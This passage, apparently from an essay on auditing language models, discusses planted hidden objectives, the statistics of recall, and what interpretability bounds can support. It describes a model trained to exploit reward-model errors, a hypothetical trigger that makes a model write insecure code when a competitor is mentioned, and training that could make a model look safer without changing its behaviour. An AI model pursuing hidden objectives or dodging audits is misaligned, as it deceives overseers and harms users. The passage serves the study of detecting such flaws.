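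Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. For the exercise, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams discovered this. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

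Three successes out of four is a recall of 75%, but with so few teams, a 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same flaw, so the result shows little about how they would do with other flaws. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability, but they could also study the model's behaviour and search its training data, so the overall result does not show how much each method contributed.

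Automated audits could provide much larger samples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to describe another's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. They gave this tool to AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. The tool describes an activation as a whole, so the agents did not need a ranked list of components.

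The number of planted problems limits what an audit can show. If investigators find every one, the number they need for 95% confidence is:

| Claimed recall | Different planted problems, all found |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | about 3,000 |

The last row corresponds to Nanda's rough standard for high reliability. Each problem must also be a random draw from the kinds that matter, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what those are. Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. For example, only circuits that researchers had built themselves passed Shi and colleagues' equivalence test. An audit with planted problems could therefore overestimate recall on problems that arise during ordinary training.

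Planted problems can also show which premise failed. If investigators miss one, the people who planted it can check whether its components were on the list, whether the prompts triggered it, and whether the scan ranked those components too low. Makou and colleagues used a similar control in their study of circuits. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that different components handled each rule, and showed that their method detected the difference. Without this control, their failure to find separate mechanisms for common and rare words could have meant that the method could not detect them.

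### Claims that a bound can support

The researchers in the coding example can claim with 99% confidence that overwriting any one discarded component would change the average score by less than 0.1. This claim applies only to prompts like those they tested, and to the metric and type of patching they used. It also depends on the diagnostic's assumptions, above all that the effects are close to additive. The claim helps someone who wants to repair the behaviour, because no discarded component is likely to be a large contributor on its own.

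A comparison between two versions of a model can be more informative than a bound on one. Suppose the old version contained a component with a verified effect of 0.8, and in the new version no candidate has an effect above 0.1 on the same prompts. An imperfect metric affects both measurements, so it is less likely to explain the difference. The comparison is misleading if the company trained the new version specifically to lower the bound, because training could do that by spreading the behaviour over more components. The model would then look safer without behaving any differently.

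The company could reasonably include the bound in a wider safety case, alongside behavioural tests and audits, if it also reported the prompts, the metric, θ and the combined effect of the discarded components. The bound cannot support the company's announcement that no mechanism for writing insecure code remains, or show that the model is honest or has no hidden trigger. Those claims also cover untested prompts and combinations of components that nobody has patched.

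A positive result requires far fewer assumptions. If researchers find a component that makes the model write insecure code when a request mentions a competitor, and the effect recurs on new prompts, they have shown that the danger exists. They don't need a complete list of components or a representative set of prompts to show this.
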